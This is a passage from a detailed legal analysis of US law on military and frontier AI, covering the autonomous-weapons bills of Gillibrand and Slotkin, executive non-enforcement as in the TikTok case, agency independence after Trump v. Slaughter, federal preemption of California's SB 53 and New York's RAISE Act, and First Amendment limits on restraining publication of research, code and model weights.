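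Gillibrand's bill bars the Pentagon from fielding an unlisted autonomous weapon unless Congress approves it, whereas Slotkin's lets the Pentagon go ahead unless Congress passes a new law to stop it. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict prefers a required vote for weapons that could kill civilians, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*. That vote should survive a constitutional challenge. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court stopped one house of Congress from cancelling an executive decision on its own, but Gillibrand's bill uses a joint resolution, which passes both houses and goes to the President.

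The anthropologist Roberto González objected in the same article that an under secretary such as Emil Michael could approve high-risk uses under Gillibrand's bill, including lethal targeting support and nuclear command. He is right about targeting support, but his objection goes too far on nuclear weapons, because a separate section bans AI from choosing nuclear targets or launching nuclear weapons, no matter who approves. González also thinks the word "appropriate" in Slotkin's bill leaves a loophole. The wording comes from a Pentagon directive, and Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that it has never been clearly defined. In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite that directive. Slotkin's bill cites the January 2023 version, so a looser directive would not automatically loosen the statute.

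Neither bill appears to have become law as of December 5, 2026, but some of their ideas are in the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished the draft on June 10, and the draft's AI provisions mostly follow a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Liang explains that the draft requires human judgment over the use of force and bans AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It leaves out Gillibrand's ban on AI choosing nuclear targets, and it is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

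The defence bill has since stalled over other matters. The House passed its own version, which leaves more to the Pentagon, by 216 to 212 on July 22. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before for the same reason. The Senate version still had only its committee's approval in mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

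### Signing statements

If Congress passes such limits, the President may sign them and issue a signing statement instructing officials to interpret them narrowly. George W. Bush issued a signing statement against the Jerusalem passport rule in 2002, and the Supreme Court agreed with him in 2015.

President Trump signed the previous defence act on December 18, 2025. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025), he said that listed sections requiring notice to Congress before certain military actions cover only actions for which advance notice is "feasible" and consistent with his constitutional powers. He also reserved the right to withhold national-security information from Congress and said he would apply limits on military personnel and equipment "consistent with" his authority as commander in chief.

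Gillibrand's 15-day notice rule would probably get the same treatment, although her 48-hour exception leaves less reason for it. Slotkin's bill is more vulnerable, because the notice that follows a waiver is the main way anyone outside the Pentagon would learn what the Secretary allowed. A signing statement doesn't change the law, and a judge can ignore it. But military officers will generally follow it, and courts rarely let individual members of Congress sue because a President has bypassed them.

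### How the TikTok law went unenforced

In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. If it didn't, companies such as Apple and Google would have to stop distributing and hosting the app from January 19, 2025, or face fines of up to $5,000 per user. On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law against a free speech challenge.

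On his first day in office, January 20, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he then renewed the pause several times. The law allowed only one extension, of no more than 90 days, as Democracy Docket's *Trump Is Using TikTok To Claim Imperial Powers* points out. The sale closed in January 2026, a year after the deadline.

Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores when the ban took effect. Despite Trump's order, they didn't restore it until February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to them that they could serve TikTok "without incurring any legal liability", as quoted in Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok ban*. So a valid statute affected these companies until the government promised them in writing that they would not be liable.

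Prosecutors choose which cases to bring, and courts seldom interfere. But a decision not to sue normally leaves the conduct illegal, and a later attorney general could still sue within the time limit, usually five years. Bondi went further in the letter the Justice Department (2025) sent to Apple on April 5, concluding that the law must not infringe the President's "core Presidential national security and foreign affairs powers". On that reading, the companies had broken no law. Lawfare reported that in many of the letters the department also "irrevocably" gave up any claims against the companies, apparently so that no successor could revive them.

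Both claims are weak. The sale of a video app is commerce with a foreign company, and Article I gives Congress power over such commerce. The President was therefore in Jackson's third category, with no power comparable to the recognition power in *Zivotofsky*. The Supreme Court also held in 1838 that the duty to see that laws are faithfully executed does not include a power to forbid their execution. Yet no court ruled on the letters. Only the Attorney General could enforce the law, the companies were satisfied with her promise, and the public did not see the letters until July 2025, after lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act.

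A federal AI statute could lose its effect in the same way if only federal officials can enforce it. The President could set aside its safety-testing requirement just by convincing the developer that nobody will ever fine it for skipping the tests, without having to convince a judge that they interfere with national defence.

### Whether an AI regulator could be independent

Congress used to be able to partly solve this problem by putting a law in the hands of a commission whose members the President could dismiss only "for cause", such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court had allowed this since *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a case about the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices.

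On June 29, 2026, the Court overruled that case in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the same commission, without claiming cause. Six justices held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so he must be able to remove the people who use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists three powers that the majority treated as executive: making rules for private parties, judging cases within the agency and suing in federal court. An AI regulator would need at least one of these powers to do much, so the President could almost certainly remove its heads without cause.

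The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition. The Court did not define the limits of executive power, so it might treat a body that only publishes advice and tests models developers volunteer differently. But if that body could force developers to hand over their models, it would probably be carrying out the law against private parties.

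Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, objected that the majority had not explained why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape its rule. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, noted that a President would probably veto any bill taking power back from these agencies, so Congress might need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Legislators who give an AI agency broad powers therefore can't count on withdrawing them if a President misuses them.

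Congress can still regulate how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that includes votes from the minority party. These rules could stop a President's appointees from hurriedly exempting a military supplier. But they could also help a President who wants no enforcement, because he could dismiss enough members to leave the commission unable to act.

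*Slaughter* mainly adds to the risk that a civilian AI statute goes unenforced, and does not make the statute invalid. The President can replace a commissioner who fines a defence contractor, but the replacement has to apply the same statute, and a court can review a rule that weakens it. Courts have much less control over a commissioner who opens no cases.

### A company's own challenges

A developer could also argue that Congress gave away too much of its lawmaking power by letting an agency write the safety rules. Congress has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for lacking one since 1935, and it rejected such a challenge 6–3 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in 2025. An instruction to set tests that reduce the risk of mass-casualty attacks would very probably be enough. Describing AI as a military matter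 may even help the government defend the statute, because courts have traditionally let Congress delegate more freely on defence and foreign affairs.

A claim under the Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes, depends more on what the developer has to reveal. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government could owe compensation for disclosing pesticide data it had promised to keep confidential. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted knowing the government might disclose it, because it had accepted disclosure as a condition of selling its products.

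A developer would reply by citing *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court held that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for farmers' property. Selling AI models isn't obviously such a benefit either. The argument is serious if a statute makes a developer publish its training methods, but much weaker if the developer only has to show test results to a regulator who keeps them confidential. Even a developer that wins will usually get money rather than an order striking the statute down.

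## Whether state AI laws would be displaced

Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI developers, so the first conflicts with federal security powers will probably involve state laws. Federal officials usually need a valid federal law to displace a state law, and the state's rules may already allow what the military needs.

### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The law requires large developers to publish safety plans and transparency reports and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*.

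Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, on condition that legislators amend it to resemble SB 53. The amendment copied California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents but left out whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

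| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Annual revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
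| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people. The law doesn't set a level of safety that a model has to reach, and the developer can change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that received a federal order to remove a safeguard could therefore often amend its plan and comply with both the order and SB 53.

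California's legislators also made several allowances for federal interests. A developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect national security or to comply with federal law, but it must describe what it removed, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The Act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

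California and New York can both accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of their own. New York's new office can approve federal laws or guidance for this purpose, according to the law firm Davis Polk. California can accept a federal standard only if it is at least as strict as the state's own. The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 is poorly suited to this use because it deals mainly with testing before release.

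### Express preemption and occupied fields

When Congress expressly preempts state law, a court must decide what the wording covers. No federal statute now has a preemption clause for frontier AI safety.

A court can also infer that Congress regulated a field so fully that it left no room for state rules, even ones that agree with federal law. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for immigrants who failed to carry federal registration papers, because Congress had occupied the field of registration. Courts have reached a similar conclusion about radiation safety at nuclear plants. Frontier AI has no comparable federal system, since the main federal scheme is voluntary and comes from the President.

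Courts usually presume that Congress did not mean to displace state health and safety laws. The presumption is weaker where the federal government has long been active, as the Supreme Court held in 2000 when it struck down Washington State's rules for oil tanker crews. Federal lawyers would therefore argue that New York's RAISE Act regulates national-security technology, while the state would call it a safety law. The state's description is more accurate, because the Act covers large developers whether or not they work for the military.

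### Conflict with federal law

Federal law also displaces a state law if a company can't obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Suppose again that a federal official tells a developer not to report a dangerous capability to a state office. If the official is applying a valid rule on classified information, the developer doesn't have to report that information to the state, but still has to report the rest. If no federal law backs the official's instruction, the developer has to file the full report.

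Federal lawyers have more arguments under the obstacle test. They might claim that publishing a model's test results defeats the purpose of export controls. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a drug company argued that a Vermont jury's verdict on its warning label was an obstacle to federal drug regulation, citing a Food and Drug Administration statement that federal law preempted such claims. The Supreme Court ruled against the company 6–3 and refused to defer to the statement, partly because it reversed the agency's long-held position.

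### Foreign-affairs preemption

A state law can also fail because it interferes with foreign policy. Massachusetts once restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma. Congress then passed its own sanctions, which the President could tighten or lift to pressure Burma's rulers. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the federal sanctions preempted the state law, because the President couldn't offer Burma full relief while Massachusetts kept its penalties. A state that barred developers from serving Chinese customers could have the same problem if Congress let the President negotiate over access to American models.

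*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) resembles a dispute over SB 53 more closely. A 1999 California law required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could make claims. The next year, President Clinton agreed with Germany to settle such claims through a voluntary fund. The Court struck down the disclosure law 5–4 because it undercut his diplomacy.

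The government might compare Clinton's fund to the voluntary testing in Executive Order 14409, but that order does not carry out an agreement with a foreign country. The comparison would be much stronger if the United States and China agreed to exchange test results confidentially and SB 53 required a developer to publish some of them.

The broadest precedent is *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968). Oregon stopped people in communist countries from inheriting property unless they could show that their government wouldn't confiscate it. No federal statute or treaty conflicted with this rule, and the Justice Department said it did not unduly interfere with foreign relations. The Supreme Court still struck it down, because state judges were using it to pass judgment on foreign governments.

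The Court hasn't since relied on *Zschernig* alone to strike down a state law, but in 2012 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, used similar reasoning against a state law that helped victims of the Armenian genocide sue insurers. The Ninth Circuit asked whether the state's real purpose fell within its traditional responsibilities and whether the law had more than an incidental effect on foreign affairs. SB 53 should pass that test because it treats American and foreign developers alike and aims to prevent deaths and serious damage.

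### Intergovernmental immunity

Even without a conflicting federal statute, intergovernmental immunity stops states from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it or its contractors. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for federal contract workers at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site, to claim compensation for illness. The state had not done the same for other workers in dangerous jobs, so the Court found that the law singled out the federal government for higher costs.

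A state law that treats all companies alike can be enforced even if it raises the federal government's costs. In 1943, the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania enforce its minimum milk price against a dairy that supplied an Army camp. But in 1963 it stopped California from applying minimum milk prices to some sales to military bases, because the state's prices conflicted with federal rules on competitive bidding. Congress could likewise use procurement law to exempt the Pentagon's AI purchases from a state requirement.

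States also can't veto the federal government's choice of contractor. In 1956, the Court reversed Arkansas's conviction of a builder who had worked at an Air Force base without a state licence, because federal officials were responsible for deciding whether the builder was fit for the job. A state licensing requirement for frontier developers would have the same problem if the state applied it to Pentagon sales, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a licence.

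### Three models under these tests

| Route | Sold to the public | Built for the Pentagon | Public model the Pentagon also uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express preemption | None without a new statute | None without a new statute | None without a new statute |
| Occupied field | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Conflict | Only if a valid federal rule forbids a disclosure | Likely for classified details | Likely only for the Pentagon's own information |
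| Foreign affairs | Weak | Weak, unless an agreement with another country covers the model | Weak |
| Intergovernmental immunity | Doesn't apply | Protects the Pentagon's choice of model | Applies if the state singles out Pentagon suppliers |

A developer has the ordinary duties under state law for a model sold only to the public. If the Commerce Department validly restricts the export of certain technical details, the developer can redact those and publish the rest.

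The version built for the Pentagon is the hardest case of the three. SB 53 has no general exemption for military customers, and it counts giving a model to any third party for use as deployment. A developer would seem to have to publish a transparency report even if the Air Force were the only user. The developer could redact the classified features, and the Pentagon could go further with a contract that forbids publishing anything about the model. But SB 53 gives way to a contract only where the two strictly conflict, so a contract that protects only classified information wouldn't excuse the developer from publishing unclassified facts.

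If a state required the Pentagon's version of an AI model to refuse certain requests, the state would be deciding what the military can buy, and a court would probably block the requirement. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit ruled against California's ban on private immigration detention centres because the ban would have let the state override the federal government's decision about how to detain people.

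A public model remains subject to state law when the Pentagon uses it. Otherwise, a developer could escape SB 53 by selling the Army one subscription. But because the Pentagon and the public use the same model, the contract clause is a weak point in the law. If Pentagon testers found a flaw and their contract barred the developer from disclosing it, the developer could argue that SB 53 no longer required it to publish anything about that flaw, even though the public version has it too. California would answer that the contract covers only what the testers found, and that the developer must still disclose what its own staff found independently.

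The nondisclosure terms in the voluntary federal testing scheme might also count as a contract with a federal agency. A developer could then reduce its duties to California by joining the scheme. State legislators could close this gap by limiting the exception to information the government produced.

### Why an executive order can't preempt state law by itself

The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court said the Clause doesn't give priority to "the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers". A President's wish for light AI regulation is a preference of this kind until Congress enacts it.

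In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court had already rejected a presidential claim that was stronger than the one in Executive Order 14365 because it relied on treaties, which the order does not. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexican nationals, and President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. Texas refused. The Court sided with Texas 6–3, because the treaties behind the ruling weren't enforceable in American courts without a statute, and the President couldn't make them enforceable on his own.

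An executive order can displace state law if the President issues it under a power that Congress or the Constitution has given him. If he used the Defense Production Act to order a company to supply a model, the Act would shield the company from state penalties for complying. The preemption would come from the Act, and the state could still argue that the order went beyond what the Act allows.

### The December 2025 order and the lawsuits

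President Trump's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), cites national and economic security as reasons for American leadership in AI and asks his advisers to draft legislation preempting state AI laws. He wanted exceptions for areas including child safety and states' own use of AI, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen.

The Commerce Department was due to identify "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026, and refer conflicting ones to the Justice Department's task force. Colorado's discrimination law was the only one Trump named in the order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

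The order also made states with onerous laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. A state can keep its law and give up the money, but legislators might repeal the law to keep the money. A state could argue in court that only Congress can attach such a condition to money it has already provided.

On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement that federal law impliedly preempts laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission "does not have the authority to preempt state law", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is slightly overstated, because a valid federal regulation can preempt state law. But a policy statement is not a regulation,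 and after *Wyeth* a judge has little reason to defer to an agency's legal opinion about preemption.

In April, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law, apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on May 14, before any court had ruled. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed it as an open question whether the task force or the commission's theory would produce a ruling before Congress acts.

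Neither of xAI's suits challenges SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The task force's argument about interstate commerce would have to overcome *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Under that ruling, a frontier AI law that treats in-state and out-of-state developers alike has a good chance of surviving.

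### The three-year clause in the Great American AI Act

Preemption by Congress would avoid most of these problems, but Congress has repeatedly failed to agree on it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republicans would try to add a ban on state AI regulation to the annual defence bill, Common Dreams reported. The bill became law without the ban.

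Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Section 121 would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. It would not have limited laws on activities "upon or after" a model's deployment. The section would have lasted three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

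The draft would probably have displaced SB 53's rules on how developers manage risks during training. The transparency report is harder to classify, because developers publish it at deployment but it describes earlier tests. California could have argued that reports of incidents involving released models were outside the clause. SB 53's duties often apply both before and after a model's release, so courts would have had to decide which parts of the statute the draft displaced.

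The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), based on part of the draft.

Section 9 of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) indefinitely bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: public disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, and could regulate how people use AI systems. The clause wouldn't clearly displace SB 53's whistleblower protections, which fall outside the three areas.

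Trahan's office explained in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that section 9 is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315. But California could argue from the word "new" that section 9 doesn't affect duties already in force when Congress passes the bill. The federal government would answer that states may not "adopt or enforce" the barred laws, and that "enforce" would add almost nothing if every existing law survived. The government's reading is probably better, though Congress could settle the question by naming the state laws in the statute.

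The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January. On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were separately working on a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. They had published no text by mid-September.

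### One national rule or several

The best security argument for a single federal rule is that one federal office could handle sensitive information better than many state offices could. A report about a newly discovered way to make a model attack power grids is valuable to an enemy, and if every state demands a copy, spies could steal it from any of those state offices. State officials often lack security clearances, and they can't check a developer's report against classified intelligence. One federal office could receive the report, warn the power companies and decide what the public can safely know.

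Speed is another reason, because a developer responding to an attack might have to file several reports with different deadlines while its engineers are still trying to stop the damage. The June export order also showed the problem with having no federal statute designed for frontier AI. In a commentary on the Great American AI Act, the Institute for Law & AI criticised the government for relying on improvised and legally questionable powers without giving Anthropic due process, and called for legislation.

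States reply that protecting people from dangerous products is one of their oldest responsibilities, and that a product is no less dangerous to civilians because the Army buys it. If a model helps criminals shut down hospitals in Los Angeles, California's emergency services have to respond. States also argue that Congress shouldn't remove their protections before putting federal ones in place. Voluntary federal testing gives the public no way to insist that a developer follow its own safety plan.

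The argument that a patchwork of state laws burdens companies is weaker for frontier developers than for AI companies in general. The Department of Justice stressed the burden on start-ups in its memorandum creating the task force. But the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York amended its law to match California's more closely. The burden could grow if many other states passed different rules.

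The security argument supports a common federal channel for sensitive incident reports, with clear limits on who can see them. It is a much weaker reason to stop states from requiring safety plans, because a developer can redact the sensitive parts. Congress could displace state law only on the sensitive reports.

Floor preemption would also require deciding whether a state law is more or less protective than the federal one, which could be disputed when security is involved. A 72-hour state reporting deadline looks more protective than a 15-day federal one, but a federal official might say that a hurried report to an insecure office makes the public less safe. Congress would need to specify how to compare the two laws and who decides. If it let the Commerce Secretary make the comparison on security grounds, the Secretary could treat almost any stricter state rule as less protective.

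## Free speech limits on secrecy, licensing and publication bans

The First Amendment bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". A developer can invoke it against a federal security order and against a state law that requires it to publish something. Courts apply different tests to four kinds of AI rule.

| Rule | Example | What the government usually has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing research | An order not to publish a paper on breaking encryption | Grave harm that is close to certain |
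| Control on releasing code or model weights | An export licence before posting model files online | If the files count as speech, an important purpose other than suppressing ideas, and a rule not much broader than that purpose needs |
| Licence to deploy a model | Safety approval before a developer sells a model | A reasonable basis, or more if the licence restricts speech |
| Duty to disclose safety information | Publishing a model's test results | For plain facts about a product, a reasonable purpose and no undue burden |

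Judges apply "intermediate scrutiny" to controls on code. They normally apply "strict scrutiny" to a rule that targets speech because of its subject or viewpoint, which means the rule must serve a compelling purpose and restrict as little speech as possible.

### The Pentagon Papers

A prior restraint is a government order that stops someone from publishing, rather than punishing them afterwards. Courts distrust it more than punishment because the public never sees what the government has suppressed. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court allowed prior restraints in a few exceptional cases, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

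In June 1971, the *New York Times* and then the *Washington Post* began publishing a secret Pentagon history of the Vietnam War. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop them and lost 6–3 in the US Supreme Court. In a short unsigned opinion, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Court said that any prior restraint carries a "heavy presumption" against its validity and that the government had not overcome it.

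The six justices in the majority each wrote separately. According to FindLaw's *New York Times v. United States Case Study*, Justice Brennan would have allowed a restraint only in wartime and only against an inevitable and immediate danger, such as a threat to troops. Justice Stewart agreed with the government that publishing some of the documents would do harm, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Later judges have used that line from his US Supreme Court concurrence as the test. Justices White and Marshall considered it important that Congress had not authorised such orders, and White added that prosecutors might still bring charges after publication.

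### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later, the government won against *The Progressive*, a political magazine that planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 the magazine sent the Energy Department a copy to check for accuracy. Officials offered to help rewrite the secret parts, the magazine refused, and the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act.

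In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren ordered *The Progressive* magazine not to publish the technical parts of Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb while the case continued. Morland said he had used only public sources, but Warren, relying partly on a statement by the physicist Hans Bethe, found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not publicly available.

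Warren gave three reasons for treating the case differently from the Pentagon Papers. That study covered events three to twenty years old. The government had given no convincing reason why publishing it would do more than embarrass the country. Most importantly, Congress had passed a statute against disclosing nuclear weapons data. But Warren wrote that he could have issued the order even without a statute, because the harm was so likely and serious.

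Warren's finding of "direct, immediate and irreparable" harm is hard to reconcile with the rest of his opinion. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone and concluded that it "could possibly" help a medium-sized country build one faster. Stewart had required much more certainty. Warren was actually comparing the harm of wrongly silencing the magazine, which a later court could correct, with the harm of a nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

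Government lawyers would probably make the same argument about a paper explaining how to use AI to design a pandemic virus. Mark and Scher treat a scheme for classifying private AI research as a classic prior restraint, and think it may survive only if a court accepts that dangerous AI meets the test in *Progressive*. A general claim that AI research could lead to disaster would probably fail. The government would have a better case against one paper containing a working method that nobody else had published.

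The magazine asked Warren to lift his order, arguing that the article's three key concepts were already public. These were separate stages, compression and radiation coupling, according to the later ruling by the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). Warren refused to lift the order. His full reasons were secret, and the defendants were not allowed to read them, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

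Meanwhile, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn identifying public sources for the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the bomb's design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy, and a newspaper published that too. The government dropped its case, the appeals court cancelled the order, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*.

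Warren's opinion is a weak precedent, though MTSU describes it as a continuing one. No other court has to follow a trial judge's temporary order, and the appeals court never decided whether he was right. The case is better evidence of how long a government can delay publication while judges consider its claim.

### The NSA and public cryptography

Governments did most serious research on cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret, until academics began publishing strong methods of their own in the 1970s. In July 1977, Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' association, that publishing such work could violate the arms-export rules. The NSA said he had acted on his own. At a conference that October, the Stanford professor Martin Hellman presented his students' work himself, because Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more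 easily than a student.

The government also put a patent secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, but lifted it after protests. In May 1978, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that using the arms-export rules to stop private researchers from sharing cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government nevertheless kept the rules in force.

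The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a system for reviewing papers before publication. In 1981, a study group that included academics recommended a voluntary system, in which researchers could send the agency their drafts and were free to ignore its advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, but the system worked only if everyone who saw a paper agreed to keep it secret. In 1989, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle, but the activist John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online.

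### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

The government had more success with software than with papers. In 1994, the State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with printed encryption programs, without a licence, but that he would need one for a floppy disk containing the same programs. Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington, D.C. assumed that the code was speech but upheld the rule, because the government wanted to stop foreigners from using the software and was not trying to suppress its ideas. The appeals court sent the case back in 1997 without deciding the free speech question, because President Clinton had moved control over most encryption software exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department.

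In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 for Daniel Bernstein in his case over Snuffle, an encryption program he wrote as a student. The court held that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so requiring a licence to post it online was a prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence on vague security grounds, had no firm deadline, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for making a computer do something.

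Bernstein's victory is not a binding precedent, though, because the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case that September and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then loosened its rules, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003 after officials said they would not enforce the remaining restrictions against Bernstein. The panel had expressly left open whether object code is protected, since Bernstein had written source code, although Mark and Scher write that the Ninth Circuit denied it protection.

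Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998 because the programs mainly performed a function. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court did not decide whether the export rules he had challenged passed that test, because the rules had just changed.

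In January 2000, the Commerce Department let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. Officials had been under pressure from Bernstein's win and from American software companies, which were losing foreign customers to competitors with fewer restrictions. None of the three cases produced a final ruling on whether the government may require a licence to publish code.

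The closest thing to an answer came from a copyright case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld an order against a hacker magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech, but held that Congress could restrict it because of what it did when run.

### Model weights

A file of model weights is further from ordinary speech than Snuffle was. Engineers read and discuss training code, but Mark and Scher point out that nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. They compare weights to object code and conclude that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, though it does protect training algorithms.

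That conclusion seems right for the file alone, but a developer could add that people use a model to write and to get information. Courts have long recognised a right to receive speech, even foreign propaganda. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at an early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it.

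A narrow licence requirement for weights therefore has a good chance of surviving. If a model can write working attack code, the government can argue that it is controlling what the file does, as it did in *Karn* and *Corley*. The government would struggle to use the same law to suppress a paper explaining how researchers trained the model. A rule limited to unpublished weights would also avoid much of the dispute. The Biden administration made such a rule in January 2025, creating an export category for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but Commerce rescinded it that May, as the Harvard Law Review notes.

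### The TikTok ruling

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. TikTok had about 170 million American users, and Congress feared that the Chinese government could make ByteDance hand over those users' data.

The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech enough for the First Amendment to apply. They then held that intermediate scrutiny applied because the concern about data had nothing to do with what people said on TikTok. They found that protecting the data was an important purpose and that Congress did not have to choose the least restrictive way of doing so. The Court also gave "substantial" respect to Congress's predictions about what China might do. TikTok had proposed disclosure rules and limits on data sharing, but the justices would not replace Congress's judgment with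 their own.

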